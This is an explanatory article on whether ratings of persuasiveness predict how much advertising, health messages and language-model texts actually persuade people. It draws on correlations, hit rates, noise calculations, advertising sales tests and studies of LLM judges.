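# Do ratings of persuasiveness predict how much language models persuade?

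## What a persuasiveness rating is and what it is meant to predict

A persuasiveness rating is a person's answer to a question about how convincing or effective a message is. Advertisers and health agencies have long collected such ratings, mostly to choose between drafts before paying to publish one. Researchers who study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use them to compare one model's writing with another's or with a person's. In each case the rating is meant to predict how much the message would change what people think or do, which is harder to observe. Health and advertising researchers have long disagreed about how well ratings predict this, and AI researchers have more recently begun to debate it too.

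In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed 642 Americans short fundraising posts for cancer charities, including two kinds written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Some were generic, and others were mismatched, meaning they were written for a different kind of reader. For example, a post meant for a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might be shown to an older, religious, right-leaning man. On a persuasiveness scale from 1 to 7, readers gave the generic AI posts an average of 4.94 and the mismatched ones 4.55. The difference was statistically significant, so someone choosing between the two kinds by their ratings would reject the mismatched posts.

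Each reader also had a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among the charities. Generic posts drew 11.1% of the bonus on average and mismatched posts 11.0%. These averages combine AI and human posts, and readers rated the two kinds of human post about equally (4.40 and 4.44), so the result only suggests that ratings and donations can differ. In another comparison from the same experiment, they agreed: readers rated AI posts above human ones (4.81 to 4.46) and gave them more of the bonus (13.3% to 10.5%). It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether donations would agree with them.

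### Judging a message, liking it and being changed by it

*Judged persuasiveness* is a rater's opinion of how convincing or effective a message is. Health researchers call it perceived message effectiveness. Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, define it as the target audience's ratings of a message's likely persuasive impact. Caffier and colleagues used a typical item, "The message in this social media post is convincing", with seven possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers usually average the answers to several such items into one score.

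The items vary, and their wording matters. Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, gave smokers one set of statements about the message ("This message is powerful") and another about its effect on the smoker ("This message discourages me from wanting to smoke"). A scale for material on physical activity, in *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, includes a question on whether the material would help to convince the reader's friends and family. Other researchers have people pick the more convincing of two texts instead of using a scale. All of these measure judged persuasiveness, including the statements about oneself. A smoker who agrees that a message discourages him from smoking is judging what caused his motivation, because he cannot know how he would have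 felt that day without the message.

*Liking* is how much a person enjoys or approves of a message, whether or not they find it convincing. A survey can ask about it directly, with a question such as "How much did you like this post?" Caffier and colleagues gave their readers buttons marked Like, Neutral and Dislike. In their second experiment, liking and judged persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.49, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The two therefore overlap, but with many exceptions. For example, a smoker can enjoy a witty anti-smoking advertisement but find it unconvincing, or be repelled by a picture of a diseased lung but find it persuasive.

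A *measured effect* is the change in attitude, intention, behaviour or sales that a message causes, estimated against a comparison group or another message. The survey question used to measure it typically doesn't mention the message. It might ask how far the person agrees, from 0 to 100, that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens. The effect is a difference between average answers, not any single answer, and it depends on both the message and the audience. A reader who already agreed may call a text excellent without changing their view. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) warn in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the experimental literature, that a message can be rated very persuasive and still leave the reader's own stance unchanged.

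A rating could also predict a model's effect on one outcome well and its effect on another badly. Most studies of AI persuasion measure self-reported agreement with a statement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and agreement may be a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. An instruction to the model to argue from information about the issue was among the most effective for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting people to sign a petition.

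The word "persuasion" causes confusion here because in advertising it usually means a stated intention to buy, or a choice of brand in a test. *Copy Test Methods to Pretest Advertisements* (Pechmann and Andrews, 2010) describes the best-known version, the ARS persuasion score of a commercial testing firm. The firm invites several hundred people to watch what they believe is a television pilot. Before the programme, they pick from lists the brands they would most like to win in a raffle. They pick again afterwards, having seen the test advertisement among others. The raw score is the percentage choosing the advertised brand after the programme minus the percentage choosing it before. It therefore measures a change in brand choice, not viewers' opinions of the advertisement or their purchases.

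### How researchers measure an effect

The basic way to measure persuasion is a randomized experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read either the message of interest or something else, then ask everyone the same question about the issue. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read, so the text caused any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used this method with 7,996 British readers. Each reader rated their agreement with five political propositions from 0 to 100, before and after reading one paragraph for each. Some paragraphs were written by people alone and some by people with AI help, and one was an off-topic control with no political stance.

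Researchers need a control group because people's answers change for reasons unrelated to the message. People think harder the second time they answer, or guess what the researchers hope to see. The control group reads an off-topic text, and researchers subtract the change in its answers from the change among people who read the message. In studies of conversations, the control group has an off-topic chat instead, such as the one with ChatGPT about a neutral subject in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Compared with that control group, champion-level competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

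In an invented example, 900 people rate their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign 300 of them to read appeal A, 300 to read appeal B and 300 to read an article about gardening. Afterwards, all 900 rate their agreement again.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Change minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal A | 47 | 53 | +6 | +5 |
| Appeal B | 50 | 54 | +4 | +3 |
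| Gardening article | 49 | 50 | +1 | – |

The measured effect is 5 points for appeal A and 3 points for appeal B, a difference of 2 points. Without the gardening group, A's effect would have appeared to be 6 points.

Some researchers ask only afterwards. Random assignment permits this because the groups should have started out level, and sometimes it is the better choice. Pechmann and Andrews report that the designers of tests for a US anti-drug campaign ruled out asking the same people twice because, with so little time between the two sets of questions, some participants might repeat their first answers on purpose and others might react against being tested. However, asking only afterwards is less precise. In the example, the after-only figures are 3 points above control for A and 4 for B. This order is wrong, only because the people assigned appeal A happened to start lower.

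The precision gained by asking people both before and after they read depends on the spread of their answers and how closely their second answers follow their first. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 30 points and a before-and-after correlation of 0.9. Individual changes then have a standard deviation of 30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 13.4 points. With 300 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 2.1 points when comparing two groups' changes, and 4.8 points when comparing only their answers afterward. Both appeals therefore clearly changed answers more than the gardening article did, but the 2-point gap between the appeals could still be due to chance.

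That is the usual predicament. Showing that a message works at all is much easier than showing that it works better than a competent rival. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two messages, at the conventional 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

people per message, where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual changes. For a 2-point difference in the example this comes to about 700 people per appeal. For a 1-point difference it is about 2,800, because halving the difference quadruples the sample. Differences this small are realistic. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than human-written ones.

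### Why people use ratings anyway

Collecting ratings costs far less than measuring changes in opinion or behaviour. One person can rate a dozen appeals for the same cause in a sitting, but measuring opinion change requires new people for each appeal, because reading one may already have changed their opinion. For each advertisement aimed at the young, the anti-drug campaign recruited 600 teenagers through interviewers in about 40 shopping malls and showed the advertisement to half of them. Even that sample could detect only differences of 10% or more. Measuring behaviour costs even more. The trial from which Baig and colleagues drew their data put messages on the cigarette packs of some 700 smokers for three weeks and paid each smoker up to $300. A campaign with twenty drafts and a deadline next month would not run such a trial for each draft. Baig and colleagues call ratings a cost-effective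 way to go through many candidate messages when nobody has data on behaviour, and Jongenelis and colleagues point to tight public health budgets.

A further reason to use ratings with AI is that some persuasion is harmful when it succeeds. An experiment on propaganda has to move some people towards the propagandist's view to measure an effect. Noels and colleagues describe one by Goldstein and colleagues in which 24.4% of people who read no article agreed with a propaganda thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The participants learned where the texts came from only after they had answered. The risk is lower with a few raters who know they are assessing propaganda, and there is none if a machine does the rating.

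Most ratings of this kind are collected for a *pretest*, a test of messages on a sample of people before anyone uses them. In advertising it is also called a copy test. A pretest can include a proper measurement of effects, as the anti-drug campaign's did. Its participants rated each advertisement for believability and strength of argument, but the campaign used those ratings only to diagnose strengths and weaknesses. Its testers recommended an advertisement for broadcast if the teenagers who saw it had stronger anti-drug beliefs or weaker intentions to use drugs than those who did not, and if it made neither worse. The cheaper and very common form of pretest collects only ratings, and the campaign runs the message with the higher average. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, observed that researchers were gathering these judgments without knowing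 much about what they mean.

Language models can now replace people in either procedure. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. A *simulated persuadee* is a language model that plays the person being persuaded and reports its belief or decision. The researcher can collect this report both before and after the persuasion attempt.

A rating is useful for choosing between two messages if the message with the higher rating usually has the larger effect. The rating need not predict how many points of agreement or how many dollars a message will bring in. Evidence that ratings can do this has to compare messages, but findings that compare people or language models are easily mistaken for it, such as a finding that the people who give high ratings are also the people who are persuaded, or that the models with the best-rated texts are the most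 persuasive on average.

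## Three correlations that answer different questions

Ratings and effects can be correlated across people, messages or language models. An *individual-level correlation* is positive if the people who rate a message higher also score higher on the outcome, such as an intention to quit smoking. A *message-level correlation* is positive if the messages with higher average ratings also have larger measured effects. A *model-level correlation* is positive if the language models with higher-rated texts also persuade more on average. Someone choosing between two drafts needs the message-level correlation, and someone comparing two chatbots needs the model-level one. Health researchers have mostly reported the individual-level correlation, which they can calculate even if everyone in the study saw the same message.

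### From people to messages

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 correlations between judged persuasiveness and attitude in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. The combined correlation was .41, and they concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. O'Keefe (2019) replied in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* that such correlations, however large, are irrelevant to choosing between messages because they compare people rather than messages.

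His argument starts from the fact that correlations do not depend on averages. If every reader of a message had rated it 20 points higher, the correlation between their ratings and their attitudes would be the same. But a pretest compares averages, and so does an experiment that measures which message works better. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation among people whether the message with the higher average rating also has the better average outcome.

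O'Keefe illustrates this with two invented scores for each person in two groups of five. Each group can represent the readers of one message, and each person's two scores can represent their rating of the message and their later attitude.

| Reader | Message A: rating | Message A: attitude | Message B: rating | Message B: attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
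| 3 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

Across all ten people, ratings and attitudes correlate at .94. But message A has the higher average rating and message B has the better average attitude, so a pretest based on ratings would pick the wrong message. In O'Keefe's second set of ten people, the correlation is also .94, but message A leads on both averages, so the pretest would pick the right message.

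The reversal barely lowers the correlation because people differ far more than messages do. Among the readers of either message the correlation is 1, and pooling the two groups only reduces it to .94. Compared with people, real messages differ even less. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages by 24 language models on 25,982 Americans, and estimated that the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 percentage points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier example about appeals and gardening, differences between messages account for only about 1% of the variance in the answers. Nearly all of an individual-level correlation then comes from differences between people, including any that existed before they read anything. For instance, O'Keefe suggests that people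 who were ready to change beforehand may rate messages as more persuasive.

The invented data show that the two correlations can diverge, but not that they usually do. Strong arguments might raise both ratings and effects, which would make both correlations positive. It is a mistake to assume this without checking, but an easy one to make. O'Keefe's examples of the mistake include a passage he had published himself a year earlier.

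Checking whether ratings predict persuasion requires a separate outcome for each message, which several of the studies cited in favour of ratings did not have. In one, everybody saw the same HIV-testing campaign. In another, each smoker watched four advertisements from a set of 100 and reported any intention to quit only after seeing all four, so the effect of each advertisement could not be separated. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies that compared versions of a message, and found that the versions' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This supports pretesting messages by measuring their effects on attitudes, but it is not evidence about ratings.

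### From messages to models

The same problem can arise between messages and models. In the invented figures below, two language models each wrote three appeals. Raters scored the appeals from 1 to 7, and an experiment measured their effects on a 100-point scale.

| Text | Average rating | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, text 1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Model X, text 2 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Model X, text 3 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
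| **Model X, average** | **5.5** | **3.0** |
| Model Y, text 1 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Model Y, text 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Model Y, text 3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| **Model Y, average** | **5.0** | **4.5** |

The ratings rank each model's own texts correctly but rank the models in the wrong order. Someone who used them to choose a model would pick X, whose texts persuade less. The *hit rate*, the share of message pairs in which the higher-rated message also had the larger effect, is 6 out of 6 for pairs from the same model and 2 out of 9 for pairs from different models. Over all 15 pairs it is 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

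Comparing more texts reduces only some kinds of error, including the error from which texts a model happens to produce. In the 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true average effects of models of the same size had a standard deviation of 0.98 points, much less than the standard deviation of 3.42 points between messages. One text per model would therefore be too few to compare them well. With 30 texts per model, as in that experiment, the uncertainty from the choice of texts falls to 3.42/√30, or about 0.6 points.

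Averaging over more texts does not reduce a bias towards one model's style, because the bias affects every text the model writes. Suppose that model Y would be rated 0.3 points higher than model X on persuasiveness alone, but raters give X's texts an extra 0.5 points for polish. Suppose also that each text's rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. Y would then correctly receive the higher average rating 43% of the time with one text from each model, but only 4% of the time with 100 texts from each. Without the bonus for polish, the same increase in texts would raise Y's chance of receiving the higher rating from 60% to over 99%.

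Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated these two kinds of error in automatic scores for translations and summaries, treating the average of unlimited human judgments as the truth. ROUGE, a common score for summaries, picked the worse system in 29.6% of pairs, and nearly all of that error was bias. But a biased score can still be the better choice if the alternative is very noisy. Some translation scores identified the better system more often than a small number of human judgments did. A persuasiveness rating could likewise be more accurate than a small persuasion experiment if the rating's bias is small.

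Bias of this kind also affects LLM judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five of them judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The contests involved nine systems, or 36 possible pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order as human voters did. GPT-6 Luna matched the human order on 21, when chance would give 18. It favoured Anthropic's systems much more than human voters did.

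More verdicts did not solve Luna's problem. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of systems with a clear enough human preference and checked how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce that preference reliably. For 22 of the pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku were enough, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. Luna's verdicts did not reliably reproduce the preference on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge. The study is evidence about bias and averaging but not about persuasion, because the human votes record which answer people preferred and not whether it changed their minds.

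Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025) point out in *JuStRank* that researchers can miss such a bias if they check a judge answer by answer, ignoring which system wrote each one. The bias can also be large. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, LLM judges preferred every system that used a language model to rank results over a set of systems that did not, completely reversing the true order.

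Ratings can also correlate strongly with persuasion across models but weakly across individual messages. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU, an older score for translations, correlated above .9 with human judgments of whole systems translating into English, but below .5 for single passages. This is probably because BLEU penalises bad translations but cannot separate average ones from good ones. The same could happen with persuasion. In the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models that often wrote incoherent or off-topic messages persuaded nobody, and almost any rater would notice such messages. Including a few such models in a comparison can produce a high correlation across models even if ratings are useless for choosing between two competent ones.

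### From a correlation to a hit rate

A correlation of .25 means little to a campaign manager, who wants to know how often the higher-rated message is really the better one. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived a conversion. For a message-level correlation *r*, it is

hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see where it comes from, imagine a graph with one dot for each pair of messages. The horizontal position is the difference between their ratings and the vertical position is the difference between their effects. A dot is a hit if both differences have the same sign, which puts it in the top right or bottom left quarter. If the correlation is zero, half of the dots are hits. As it rises, the dots crowd towards the diagonal that runs through those two quarters, and the formula gives the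 share that falls in them.

| Correlation | 0 | .16 | .25 | .40 | .50 | .70 | .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 55% | 58% | 63% | 67% | 75% | 86% |

For example, the heights of fathers and sons correlated at .40 in data from 1896, which means that the taller of two fathers has a 63% chance of having the taller son. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, note that a correlation of .5 counts as large by a common rule of thumb. A pretest with that correlation would still pick the worse of two messages a third of the time.

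The conversion assumes that ratings and effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, and that the pairs are random. Real pretests often compare similar drafts, so their correlation and hit rate may be lower than in a more varied set of messages. The formula can still be used to compare different studies on one scale. For example, an earlier review by O'Keefe of 151 message pairs found a hit rate of 58%, which corresponds to a correlation of about .25.

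### How noise lowers the hit rate

Researchers never observe a message's true effect, only an estimate from a limited number of people. Random error in the estimates makes any predictor look worse than it is, which statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in ratings and effects are independent,

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the effects)

where reliability is the share of the variance between messages' scores that comes from real differences and not from random error.

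Suppose that the true effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that an experiment estimates each effect with a standard error of 2 points. Squaring these gives the variances, so real differences contribute 1 and random error contributes 4. The reliability of the estimated effects is 1/(1 + 4), or .2. Even ratings that followed the true effects exactly would have an observed correlation of only √.2, or about .45, and a hit rate of about 65%. If the ratings had a reliability of .8 instead of 1, the figures would be .40 and 63%.

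The next table repeats the calculation for other standard errors. It calculates the number of readers using the standard deviations from the earlier example, which were 30 points for single answers and 13.4 for changes between a first and second answer. A shared control group doesn't affect these comparisons, because subtracting the same number from every message's result leaves their order unchanged.

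| Standard error of each effect | Readers per message, asked only afterwards | Readers per message, asked before and after | Reliability of the effects | Highest expected correlation | Highest expected hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,600 | 720 | .80 | .89 | 85% |
| 1 | 900 | 180 | .50 | .71 | 75% |
| 2 | 225 | 45 | .20 | .45 | 65% |
| 4 | 56 | 11 | .06 | .24 | 58% |

A standard deviation of 1 point in true effects is realistic for political advertising. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, a correction to a 2024 article by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, reports how much true effects on vote choice varied among advertisements that American campaigns tested for themselves. The standard deviation was 1.4 points in 2018. In 2020 it was 0.5 points for races below the presidency and 0.3 for the presidential race. With a true standard deviation of 0.5 points,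 even a standard error of 1 point gives a reliability of only .2. Reaching that standard error would take 900 viewers per advertisement if researchers surveyed them only after they saw it.

The AI-written messages in the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues differed more, but each had fewer than 36 readers on average. If the readers' answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for each message was at least 5 points and the reliability was at most .32. Even a perfect rating would then have an expected hit rate of at most about 69%. The experiment was designed to compare models, which had about a thousand readers each, so despite its size it is a poor test of ratings for single messages.

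### What a low hit rate can and cannot prove

A hit rate of 58% could come from a perfect rating and very noisy effects, as in the last row of the table, or from a weak rating and precisely measured effects. To estimate how well ratings predict true effects, a researcher can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the effects' reliability. For an observed correlation of .25 and a reliability of .2, this gives .56, or a hit rate of 69%. With a reliability of .8, it gives .28, or 59%. When reliability is low, a small mistake in estimating it changes the result a lot. It makes sense to correct only for error in the effects, because a campaign cares about true effects but has to choose using ratings that contain error.

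A study needs about 300 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true hit rate of 58% from guessing at the 5% significance level, and about 780 pairs for a true hit rate of 55%. If a study finds 10 hits in 20 pairs, the ratings could be worthless or quite good.

Random error can also raise the hit rate if the same people supply both the ratings and the outcomes. Suppose two messages are equally good, but one happens to get more sympathetic readers. Those readers may rate it higher and agree with it more, so it will tend to lead on both averages. With an individual-level correlation of .4, this alone would produce a hit rate of 63%, even though the messages are equally good. Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting ratings from one group and measuring effects on another.

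A hit rate also doesn't measure how much persuasion is lost with each mistake. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal messages does little harm, and a weak predictor can be worth using when messages differ a lot. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3.42 points and ratings correlate with them at .25, choosing the higher-rated of two messages gains about 0.5 points on average over choosing at random, and choosing the highest-rated of twenty gains about 1.6. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, the gains are less than 0.1 points with two messages and about 0.2 with twenty.

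A low hit rate is therefore strong evidence against ratings only if it comes from many pairs and precisely measured effects, and then only for messages like those tested. Noise can explain a low hit rate, but that isn't evidence that the ratings work. Having more people read each message would help identify the cause. The hit rate should rise if the cause is noise, but if it stays near 50%, the ratings don't predict which message persuades more.

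## Advertising pretests checked against sales

Advertisers can check a pretest against what people later buy. If households shown one shampoo commercial buy 20% more of the shampoo than comparable households shown another, a researcher can check which commercial viewers preferred in the pretest. Few researchers have published such comparisons, because sales tests are slow and expensive and the companies that pay for them seldom release the results.

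The cleanest of these tests used split cable. *Case Studies in Advertising* describes the best-known system, BehaviorScan, which the research firm IRI ran in the 1980s and early 1990s. In specially wired towns, IRI could send different television advertising to matched panels of households and track their purchases with store scanners. In a copy test, the panels saw different commercials for the same brand, and in a weight test, one panel saw more advertising than the other. Households did not choose which advertising they received, so a difference in purchases too large to be chance can be attributed to the advertising.

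### Five pairs of commercials with known sales

The best-known comparison of pretests with split-cable sales is a project that the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an American industry body, completed in 1990. As Haley and Baldinger report in *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, the ARF first spent three years asking advertisers for old test results but got few that it could use. It then considered an experiment covering every aspect of pretesting, but this would have cost about $2 billion. Instead, a committee looked for pairs of commercials that had already produced significantly different sales in split-cable tests, and pretested only those. It wanted ten pairs but had found five by 1989.

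All ten commercials were for established brands of food or health and beauty products. In each pair, one commercial had produced between 8% and 41% more sales than the other. The researchers pretested every pair by six methods, with 400 to 500 interviews per method for each pair, or 12,000 to 15,000 in all.

Commercial testing firms ran three of the methods on air, using their normal procedures, which the ARF kept confidential. For the other three, interviewers recruited people in shopping centres near the split-cable towns, in places where the commercials had never run. Each person watched a ten-minute programme whose one break contained the test commercial and two others. In one method, people answered questions before and after the programme, and in another they answered them only afterwards. In the third, they saw the commercial again on its own before answering questions about it.

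The project tried about 35 measures. These are some of their hit rates for picking the commercial that had sold more:

| Measure | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the ad is "one of the best I've seen recently" | 93% |
| Liking for the commercial, on a five-point scale | 87% |
| Recall of the brand, given only the type of product | 87% |
| Agreement that the ad "told me something new about the product" | 87% |
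| Overall rating of the brand, from "poor" to "excellent" | 84% |
| First brand that comes to mind for the type of product | 73% |
| Disagreement that the product "doesn't perform as well as this ad claims" | 53% |
| Share of a fixed number of points given to the brand | 47% |
| Brand the viewer is most likely to buy | 38% |
| Viewer "definitely will buy" the brand | 35% |

Measures of liking had the best record. Haley and Baldinger call this the most surprising finding, because researchers had long avoided asking viewers to judge commercials as experts would, and had generally thought that a commercial could sell whether or not people liked it. Purchase intentions did worse than a coin toss, but the margin could easily be chance. "Definitely will buy" was right in 7 of 20 cases (35%).

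None of the questions were about whether the commercial was convincing, so the project did not test judged persuasiveness. The measures that Haley and Baldinger classify as "persuasion" are ratings of brands, choices between brands and intentions to buy them. Because separate groups of people saw the two commercials in each pair, the difference between the groups' average brand ratings estimates an effect on attitude. It is not a pure estimate, since the question began "Based on the commercial you just saw". The hit rate of 84% is therefore mainly evidence that a commercial's effect on attitudes predicts its effect on sales.

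The items closest to a persuasiveness rating gave mixed results. Viewers' ratings of whether they had learned something new identified the better seller 87% of the time, but their ratings of whether they trusted the commercial's claims did so only 53% of the time. Liking may include some judgment of the commercial's content, since Haley and Baldinger found that likable commercials were informative as often as they were entertaining.

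Liking might also increase sales in ways that a persuasiveness rating would not measure. Haley and Baldinger list several hypotheses from the advertising researcher Alex Biel, including that viewers watch a commercial they like more often, argue with it less, or transfer their liking to the brand. Extra viewing would matter more over a year at home, where people can ignore a commercial they dislike, than in a pretest they have agreed to sit through.

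### How much five pairs can prove

The 87% hit rate for liking was 13 hits in 15 comparisons, with three methods each testing the same five pairs of commercials. If the comparisons were independent, guessing would produce 13 or more hits only 0.4% of the time. But if people in one shopping centre like a commercial, people in the next will probably like it too, so the three methods mostly repeat the same evidence.

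Counting one verdict per pair, decided by the majority of the three methods, is safer. Liking then predicts either four or five of the five pairs correctly, depending on whether its two misses fell on the same pair. Guessing would get at least four right 19% of the time and all five right 3% of the time. A perfect score would still have a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 100%, so it would not quite rule out guessing, even if no other measures had been examined.

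The ARF tested about 35 measures. A useless measure had a 1 in 32 chance of calling all five pairs correctly, so 35 of them would produce about one perfect score on average. Haley and Baldinger list eight measures that had a perfect score in at least one of the three shopping-centre methods. That is more than the one to three expected from luck, a range that depends on how similar the methods' results were. But three of the eight were versions of liking, and liking correlated at .87 with the brand measures, so the successes of the two groups are not independent evidence.

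The project then multiplied together the best measures from different groups. Five of these combinations, including liking with recall, were right in 14 of 15 comparisons. This result probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers chose the measures by their success on the same five pairs.

The choice of pairs also made the test easier. The ARF left out pairs whose sales did not differ significantly, and even some that differed significantly but by only one or two percentage points. If a measure has a message-level correlation of .5 with sales effects, its hit rate is 67% for random pairs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, its hit rate is 88% for pairs whose sales effects differ by two standard deviations of such differences. Liking could therefore have scored 87% in this project and still be wrong on about a third of ordinary pairs of drafts. The project also could not show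 how often a pretest finds a clear favourite when two commercials sell equally well.

### The dispute over liking

Rossiter and Eagleson (1994), in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, reanalysed the results using a stricter standard. They kept a measure only if at least 90% of its predictions were correct and it beat chance at the 10% significance level. Most of the 35 measures failed. About half of the survivors involved liking and half did not, so Rossiter and Eagleson concluded that the ARF had overstated the importance of liking. They added that later tests suggested liking also fails as a general measure. They thought "pre/post persuasion", the change in people's brand preferences from before to after they see the commercial, was a better candidate.

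Haley and Baldinger had insisted that a study of five pairs could not reject any measure. The disagreement is partly about how accurate a measure has to be. A measure with a true hit rate of 90% would get three or fewer of five pairs right only 8% of the time, so a score that low is fair evidence that it is not that accurate. A measure with a true hit rate of 65% would do that badly 57% of the time. Rossiter and Eagleson could reasonably reject most of the measures as near-certain guides, but some of those may still be modestly useful.

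The project itself gave little support to their preferred measure, before-and-after changes in brand choice. Van Pelt, an executive at the testing firm Gallup & Robinson, wrote that many people were surprised by how weakly it had performed. But only one of the three shopping-centre methods had included this measure, so there were at most five comparisons. The case for it depends on other data, much of it from firms that sell such tests.

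Van Pelt's firm also tested eight television commercials. Across viewers, liking for the commercial correlated at .66 with ratings of the brand but at only .13 with recall. Dubitsky and Walker's *Why Liking Matters* found a moderate correlation between liking and established measures of effectiveness in a large database of pretests. Neither result involves sales, and a correlation across viewers can arise because people who already like a brand enjoy its advertising.

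In *Does ad likability in copy testing predict the ad's campaign performance?*, Bergkvist and Rossiter (2005) pretested four advertisements, ran them in a simulated campaign, and then measured the same people's responses to the brands again. For all four, how much people liked the ad in the pretest predicted their responses to the brand in the pretest, but not their responses after the campaign.

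This is a reason to distrust correlations between answers people give in the same sitting. It does not establish whether the better-liked of two commercials sells more, because the people compared all saw the same advertisement, and O'Keefe's objection to individual-level correlations applies to weak correlations as well as strong ones.

Recall did as well as liking in the main ARF results, but it has a poor record elsewhere. Slides by the Marketing Accountability Standards Board (MASB 2010), an industry body with links to testing firms, collect earlier comparisons with split-cable sales. Recall correctly indicated the sales result in 12 of 20 weight tests and 2 of 7 copy tests. That is 52% overall, close to the rate expected from guessing, compared with 87% on five pairs in the ARF results. The recall questions may have differed from the ARF's most successful one, which gave viewers only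 the type of product as a cue.

### Scoring advertisements against a list of principles

A pretest can check whether an advertisement follows rules that worked in earlier research, instead of asking viewers for their reactions. Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, tested this approach with a checklist of 195 principles, such as not mixing rational and emotional appeals. Raters judge how well an advertisement applies each relevant principle. A spreadsheet then adds up the scores to give the Persuasion Principles Index, with more weight on principles that concern strategy or have more evidence behind them.

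Armstrong and colleagues recruited 17 raters without special expertise, mostly students, and trained them for about an hour. Five raters scored each of 96 pairs of print advertisements, taking about 45 minutes per pair. Both advertisements in a pair were for the same product and brand, and the products were ones that buyers think about carefully. The outcome was recall, the share of readers who could accurately describe the advertisement a day later.

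The advertisement with the higher consensus score was remembered better in 74.5% of pairs. Single raters' scores predicted the better-remembered advertisement 61.0% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues also ran an ordinary pretest, asking people online how likely they were to consider or buy each product, and its predictions were right 57.0% of the time. Guesses by people with some advertising experience were right 55.4% of the time.

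These comparisons favour the index in some ways. The advertisements dated from 1981 to 2002, so people in the ordinary pretest had to imagine shopping for the products years earlier. The index's creators were also partly familiar with the set of pairs, because an earlier study by Armstrong and a colleague had checked 40 of the principles against pairs from the same series of books. Armstrong had dropped one minor principle partly as a result. That is unlikely to explain much of the 74.5% hit rate, but it makes an independent test more valuable.

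A larger problem, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, is that recall is a poor substitute for persuasion. People might remember a friendly polar bear in a soft-drink advertisement without wanting the drink. Armstrong and colleagues cite a correlation of .52 between recall and intention to buy. If the same correlation holds between advertisements, the better-remembered of two would produce the stronger intention to buy only about 67% of the time.

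*Extending validity testing of the Persuasion Principles Index* (Hartnett, Greenacre and colleagues, 2020) repeated the procedure with sales as the outcome. Mars, the confectionery and pet food maker, supplied sales results for 242 matched pairs of television advertisements, nearly fifty times as many as in the ARF project. The index picked the advertisement that sold more in 55% of the pairs, with a confidence interval from 49% to 61%. Removing unreliable ratings, as Armstrong and colleagues had recommended, did not make the predictions more accurate.

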